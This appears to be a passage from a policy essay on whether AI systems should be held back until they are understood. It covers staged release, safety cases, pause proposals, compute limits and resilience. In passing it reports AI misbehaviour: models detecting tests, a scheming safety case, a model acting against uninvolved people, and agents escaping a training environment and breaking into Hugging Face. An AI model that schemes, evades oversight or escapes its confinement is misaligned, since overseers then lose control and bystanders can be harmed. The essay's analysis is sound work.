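D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here x is a request and g(x) is the type of outcome, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. Suppose the regulator kept 10,000 requests from the March review, and the April model produces a different type of outcome for 40 of them. Then D is 0.4%, and someone can read all 40 in an afternoon to see whether the changes are improvements. If the model gets a million requests a day, about 4,000 now have a different type of outcome.

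This measure doesn't detect when a correct answer becomes a wrong one, because both count as answering. Old requests also don't cover new situations, so *RADE* recommends testing each update on a fresh set of requests as well.

Updates can arrive faster than anyone can review them. In July 2026 Google planned to release new models and updates almost every month, according to Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2*. Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing a safety argument for one Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. At that pace, a review could be about three versions out of date when it appeared.

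Regulators could instead approve a plan in which the manufacturer sets out what it intends to change and how it will check each change. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) cites principles for such plans that the medical-device regulators of the United States, Canada and Britain published in 2023. A plan of this kind suits a device that reads one kind of scan, but it is much harder to write for a general model, because the makers cannot list everything the model might learn.

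### Medicines and people

Scherer (2017) concludes in *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks* that people can accept not knowing how something works if it is thoroughly tested before sale. Doctors have long used treatments that nobody understood. Edward Jenner developed a smallpox vaccine in the 1790s, nearly a century before anyone discovered viruses, when the leading theory was that bad-smelling fumes spread disease. Doctors still prescribe tricyclic antidepressants with only hypotheses about why they work. Scherer expects courts to demand more testing of AI, but doubts that a regime like that of the US drug regulator would be practical for it.

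The history of medicine shows that people can sometimes use a product responsibly without understanding how it works. But a drug trial is informative partly because later pills contain the same molecule as those tested, whereas a system that keeps learning may have changed since its tests. Unlike a drug, some models can also detect when they are being tested.

People are a closer comparison, since they learn and can pretend. Matthias remarks that examinations, psychological tests and rituals of introduction exist because nobody can look into another person's head. Employers check references, start new staff on small tasks and give them more authority as they prove reliable, without ever understanding how their brains work. The same approach is reasonable for many AI systems.

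Employers also rely on knowledge of people that they don't have of AI. They have known other people all their lives, so they can guess fairly well how someone who is kind and careful at work will behave elsewhere. Similar guesses about language models have often failed, as when a model that rarely cheated on ordinary tasks took harmful action in a long one. A developer can also replace a model in an evening, while a person's character rarely changes that quickly.

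The largest difference is that one system can work in many places at once. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of models that control robots, warns of correlated errors among machines that run the same model. Suppose a doctor makes a certain mistake only in a situation that comes up once a year. If 10,000 hospitals use one model with the same fault, it will make the mistake about 27 times a day. But 27 similar mistakes a day are easier to notice than one a year, and the developer can correct every copy at once. Whether many copies are safer or more dangerous than many people therefore depends on whether someone is looking for repeated mistakes.

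### Letting a system out in stages

In a staged release, developers give a system to a few users, watch what happens and then let in more, much as employers extend trust gradually. This works well when failures are small and visible. Even after 3,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000.

Suppose the developer first allows only 30,000 uses, which at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about 30 failures. If there are none, the upper limit on the rate falls to about 1 in 10,000, and the developer can allow 300,000 uses with the same worst case of about 30. Each tenfold increase risks roughly the same number of failures, however widely people eventually use the system.

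Staged release became common for the most capable models in 2026. In June, Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after unveiling them because a US government order barred foreign nationals from using them. On June 26, the government let Mythos 5 return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (O'Brien (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The same day, OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 Sol model to government-approved customers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal (2026), *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*).

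A developer can also release some of a system's abilities before others. In September OpenAI planned a broad release of its model Astra but kept the model's strongest hacking abilities for a limited group of testers (Fried, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, 2026). Later that month Google gave Gemini 4 Argon a limited release and withheld it from the public for the time being (AFP, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

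These releases were mainly a response to what criminals might do with the models, and giving defenders access first is a sensible way to reduce that risk. Early access for defenders reveals less about how a model itself tends to behave. In July, the month after Mythos 5 went back to its small group of users, the UK AI Security Institute found in a test that the model would act against uninvolved people. A few trusted security experts also use a model very differently from the public, so a first stage without incidents is weak evidence that the next will be safe.

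Staged release fails if the first serious failure is a catastrophe, if the harm takes years to appear, or if the system behaves well until it has enough access to do otherwise. Each stage must also be reversible. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

### Putting the argument in writing

Developers need a basis for deciding when to move from one stage to the next. The review *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (April 2026) notes growing interest in using safety cases for this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It can draw on all four kinds of evidence in the table, but it can expire. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers are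 supposed to keep the document up to date until they retire the system.

Google DeepMind published one in 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developers did not intend. In outline, the argument was:

1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both top human-level stealth and at least a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Tests show that the model lacks at least one of these.
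3. So the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praises the argument's clarity but challenges its first step. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Both were accidents that involved no stealth, and Knight Capital's loss was below the $1 billion that the reviewers had set as severe. But the CrowdStrike failure shows that a single bad change can get past ordinary checks, which might be all a scheming model needs.

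The reviewers also wanted the safety case to state what would make it invalid. Developers are steadily undermining the second step by working hard to give new models more awareness of their situation, because that awareness makes the models more useful. The reviewers also could not tell whether Google had used the document in deciding to release the model or had written it only as research. Even so, they could find these weaknesses only because Google had published its reasoning.

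The person who approves a release may not understand the written case for it, especially if an AI wrote much of it. Barrett and colleagues propose testing that person on five abilities: to explain the case, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. The person would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues worked through the method for a fictional robotics company but have not yet tried the tests on real decision-makers. Their proposal makes "until it is understood" a more practical condition, because the person would need to understand the reasons for releasing the system, which is far easier than understanding every computation inside it.

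### Who answers for what nobody foresaw

Matthias wrote about learning lifts to work out who is responsible when such machines do harm. He argues that people are responsible for something only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened. For an ordinary machine, we can tell from the manual who had control. The manufacturer describes what the machine will do, and an operator who uses it as described accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.

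No manual can fully describe a machine that keeps learning after it is sold. Matthias imagines a robot pet that learns to gallop to save its battery, and then runs into a child. Neither the manufacturer nor the parents told it to gallop. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap" in which nobody can justly be blamed.

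Matthias infers too quickly that a manufacturer who cannot foresee a particular act cannot foresee the kind of harm it causes. The manufacturer could not foresee the gallop, but it could foresee that a robot experimenting with its own gait might run into someone, and could have limited its speed. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer may be at fault for not advertising a machine's dangers properly. He also considers statistical knowledge, such as that 97% of lifts perform close to their best, but dismisses it because it does not guarantee that a machine will make no errors. Such knowledge still matters a great deal when deciding whether to release a machine. A company that releases a machine expecting one trip in a million to injure someone has accepted that risk, even if it cannot predict which trip.

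*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) divides the later debate between "fatalists", who think nobody can close the gap, and "deflationists", who think existing institutions can cope with it. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, by the philosopher Daniel Tigard, denies that technology creates such a gap. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher argues that people should sometimes welcome one, because sparing people some tragic choices can be an advantage of autonomous machines.

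Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that there are too many responsible people rather than too few. He starts from a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. It would be callous of the driver to call this bad luck and walk away. He owes the parents an explanation, because he caused the death and had a duty to guard against such accidents. In Kiener's view, the same applies to everyone who contributed to a crash by a self-driving lorry, including its engineers, testers and owner. Each is answerable, and adding more people does not reduce what any of them owes.

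This is convincing about explanations, but it leaves part of Matthias's problem unsolved. The blameless driver should answer the parents' questions and perhaps apologise, but nobody should punish him. Matthias could agree and still maintain that nobody is to blame. Victims can get compensation even when nobody is at fault, for instance through insurance, which Matthias mentions as a way for society to share the cost of accidents. Kiener's account is hard to apply in practice because the right person has to be found among dozens of contributors. Developers could make that easier by naming whoever approves each stage of a release.

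## Would developers and governments wait that long?

AI companies have so far accepted only short delays. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and to work on making the model behave as intended. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a training environment. Amodei bets that interpretability will become able to diagnose advanced models reliably sometime between 2030 and 2035. A company that confined its models until then would wait for years, and Amodei notes that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

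### Pausing for six months, or until scientists agree

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signers asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They also wrote that no one, "not even their creators", could understand, predict or reliably control the newest systems, which is close to the first premise of the argument for confinement.

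More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, but no leading company paused. Elon Musk, who signed it, announced his own AI company that July.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compares studying them to learn about the risks of later models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because current models show the behaviour that worries people.

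The same institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, with no time limit, until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The ban would not cover today's chatbots. Its conditions are less demanding than knowing all of a system's processes, since scientists could agree that something is safe without fully understanding it. But the signers did not specify who would judge whether a consensus exists. A regulator would also have to know before a training run whether it might produce a superintelligence, and forecasts of capability aren't yet good enough for that.

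### A limit on the next model

On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. They also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one.

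The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where to set it, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that did not. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the post, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

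That is a little unfair to the underlying idea. In Pachocki's version, which Kaplan summarises, each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone. The argument for confinement needs this kind of stopping rule, but here it applies to the next model instead of existing ones. Downes still has a point, though, because nobody has yet specified the milestone.

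Pachocki suggests pretraining loss as a yardstick. One advantage is that it reflects better methods as well as more computing power. Companies are getting more out of the same amount of computation, so a METR employee quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase prefers pretraining loss to a limit on computing power.

Kaplan replied on December 4 with three objections. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets them out with his figures. The simplest is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than its o3 but scores lower on Anthropic's measure of overall capability (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

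Kaplan also argues that companies could make the number worse without making the model weaker. Changing how the model splits text into tokens can have this effect. Suppose a model gives each of two successive tokens a probability of 0.5. Its average error per token is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If its makers merge the two into one longer token, the model gives that token a probability of 0.25, and the error is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. The model predicts the text as well as before, but its error per token has doubled. Inspectors could correct for this change by measuring the error per character. Other changes to training might be harder to detect.

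His remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that do not do what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for this kind of training, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica adds another of Anthropic's worries, that companies could use the wait to find better training methods, and progress might then jump as soon as the limit rose.

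If Ivanov's estimate from downloadable models also holds for the leading companies' models, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Capabilities that would have arrived in one year would then take up to two years. That could still be a much longer delay than any company has accepted.

Kaplan would also track models' overall capability after all training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He thinks these measures could work alongside a waiting period that Amodei (2026) proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, as part of an outline for legislation. The proposal would bar a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing it. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version.

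Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, modelled the effects of such delays. The 60-to-90-day rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day rule by about two weeks. Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. These are uncertain median estimates from a model, and Lifland thinks the last figure is slightly too low, but they suggest that delaying one step can delay the whole process by much less.

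### What waiting would cost

Confining the systems people already use would be far more disruptive than holding back new ones. OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Confining ChatGPT until researchers understood it would take it away from about one person in seven worldwide. Pausing work on its successor should be politically easier, because users would keep the tool they already have.

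A pause would still be expensive for Anthropic. In a November securities filing, Fortune reported that month, the company disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter. Revenue had grown about twelvefold in a year, and Anthropic presumably signed the contracts expecting more growth. If it stopped releasing better models while its rivals continued, it would probably lose customers but still have to pay for the computers.

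Developers cannot recall models that people have already downloaded. A ban on training large new models would leave these in circulation, and anyone with enough skill and computing power could keep improving them through further training. This is an argument for acting before a dangerous model can be downloaded.

OpenAI argues that companies need shared rules so that cautious ones are not left behind. Whether a promise would be enough depends on what each company stands to gain by breaking it. Suppose two companies must each choose whether to wait, with these invented payoffs:

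| | Rival waits | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 3 | 0 |
| Company goes ahead | 2 | 1 |

Going ahead alone is worth only 2 because the company wins the market but may cause a disaster. If the company thinks its rival will wait with probability q, waiting is worth 3q on average and going ahead is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, so waiting is better when q is above one half. Outside inspectors may be enough here, because each company mainly needs good evidence that the other has stopped.

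If going ahead alone is worth 4 instead of 2, the average value of going ahead is 1 + 3q, which is always more than the 3q from waiting. The company will then go ahead even if it is certain that its rival will wait, so inspectors cannot help unless someone also penalises cheating.

Amodei's plan gives outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and he wants governments to be able to block dangerous training. He notes that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), OpenAI leaders Altman and Pachocki call the incentives of commercial and national competition "hard to escape" and favour an international body that could slow development when necessary.

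By late 2026, the US government had obtained something much weaker. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

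### A promise that did not last

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, even if other developers carried on. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

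In terms of the table, Anthropic did not want to be the company that waits while its rival goes ahead. The argument is reasonable for any single company, but if every company acts on it, none of them will wait.

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers object that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The organisers also cite the February decision. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, ranging from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster.

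Amodei's defence is that a company at the front can pull others towards better practices, for instance when job candidates tell rival firms why they chose Anthropic. He calls this a "race to the top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence to stay at the front, which encourages others to join both races.

Anthropic's later six-week delay shows that a company can still choose to wait after giving up its promise to do so. But since February, outsiders can no longer count on Anthropic to wait, so a rival deciding whether to wait has less reason to assume that Anthropic would do the same.

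### Whether understanding could catch up

Waiting is useful only if researchers learn enough in the meantime. In the autumn of 2026, a METR team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up over the next year.

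The figure of two is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

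A simple calculation shows why the speed-up matters for anyone who wants to wait. Suppose developers build c new generations of models a year and researchers come to understand u generations a year. After t years, researchers are t(c − u) generations behind. If development then stops, the number of years they need to catch up is

W = t(c − u)/u = t(c/u − 1)

Suppose developers build one new generation of models a year and researchers come to understand half a generation a year. After four years of work, the wait, W, is 4 years. If AI doubles the speed of development but not of understanding, W rises to 12 years. If it doubles both, W is still 4 years. The wait gets shorter only if AI speeds up understanding more than development.

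METR's evidence mostly covers tasks with clear answers, where developers can easily tell whether a model has improved. Explanations of a model's inner workings are much harder to check, so AI may well speed up that research less. Companies could partly offset this by assigning more staff and computers to the research. The formula also assumes that researchers can learn what they need from existing models. If Amodei is right about the bacteria, they will have to wait for more capable models to learn some of it.

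Amodei and Lifland disagree about how long the wait would be. Amodei thinks a year or two of extra time could make a large difference. Lifland doubts that people are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe, even with AI's help, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

They would also have to agree on when the waiting should start. Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than on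 what it had observed. So informed people could disagree for months about whether a written rule applied, even with access to the company's data.

### The biologists who stopped

Scientists have paused promising research before. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, about a new technique for joining DNA from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and inserting DNA from animal viruses into bacteria.

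The pause would last until people had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. Better confinement could therefore end the pause even if much about the hazards was still unknown. Researchers widely complied. In February 1975, about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter confinement for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated.

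This gives some support to the view that waiting is possible. The biologists stopped before anyone was known to have come to harm, even though they were competing for scientific credit. But they gave up much less than AI companies would. The main pause lasted about seven months and covered a few kinds of experiment. Few laboratories could do the work, and most depended on public grants, which gave governments a simple way to enforce the later rules. Nobody was selling a product made with the technique, and Genentech, the first major company to use it, began in 1976, after the pause.

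Biologists could also trust their confinement more than AI developers can trust theirs. Besides sealed rooms, they used weakened bacteria that were very unlikely to survive outside a laboratory. AI developers have no equally dependable way to make a model useless to someone who steals it.

### Chips and talks with China

Governments have one means of control over AI that they lacked over biology, because training a leading model takes advanced chips and large data centres. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and it relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Large data centres are hard to hide, so inspectors could probably find most of the places where someone could train a leading model.

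The supply is also very uneven. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which is in the United States. An American government that wanted its companies to slow down could therefore accept some delay without falling behind China. Amodei supports three bills to tighten controls on chips, and argues that the United States can restrain China in ways other than racing.

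Limiting chips gives less control over AI progress if that progress comes from better methods. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain Anthropic's acceleration. But AI systems that do research also run on chips, so Lifland's group favours limiting the total computing power that companies may use for AI research, including experiments, AI systems that do research, and the final training run.

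Using chip controls to keep a lead may also make an agreement harder to reach. China has less reason to promise to slow down if the United States is already slowing it down with those controls, although it might accept limits in exchange for looser ones. Lifland proposes that the United States pause first, partly to show China it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei regards a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

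The two governments did start talking in 2026. After a summit in September, the White House announced a dialogue on AI and a hotline for reporting incidents. In November, Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", and according to the Chinese account, AI should remain "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Neither account included a limit on training or a way to check one, whereas the biologists at Asilomar had a list of experiments and matching precautions after four days. A hotline would help after an accident, but it does not give either country a reason to wait.

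### Preparing for failures instead

If nobody will wait long enough, people can try to make failures less damaging. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to transform society, but argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast this happens. They favour many kinds of defence, of which making AI systems behave as intended is only one. They say resilience is the most neglected of these defences and must become central.

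Altman and Pachocki define AI resilience as everything society can put in place to anticipate, withstand, adapt to and recover from disruption by AI. They compare it to the seat belts, traffic laws and crash tests that made cars acceptable. Most resilience measures work even if nobody knows what a particular system will do. A hospital that can run on paper for a week is safer whether its computers fail because of an AI, a criminal or a flood. Unlike a domestic pause, resilience also protects against downloaded and foreign models.

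Resilience may soon be less neglected. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to it. But the need for resilience is also growing. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than people can guard against the risks.

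Preparation works best against harms that people can recover and learn from, and it may not be enough against a severe one. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a forecast from someone with an interest in how his rivals are regulated. But if he is even roughly right, being able to run the hospital on paper for a week would not be enough, and the people who normally repair such damage would have to work without a functioning internet.

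Slow adoption would not necessarily help either. Kapoor and colleagues are probably right that businesses and governments will take years to reorganise around AI, which gives people time to prepare for many of its effects. But OpenAI's agents got out during a test inside the company, before any customer had adopted them. Resilience also takes time to build, since power companies and hospitals take years to replace equipment. Altman and Pachocki want the world to be able to slow AI development partly so that this work can keep up.
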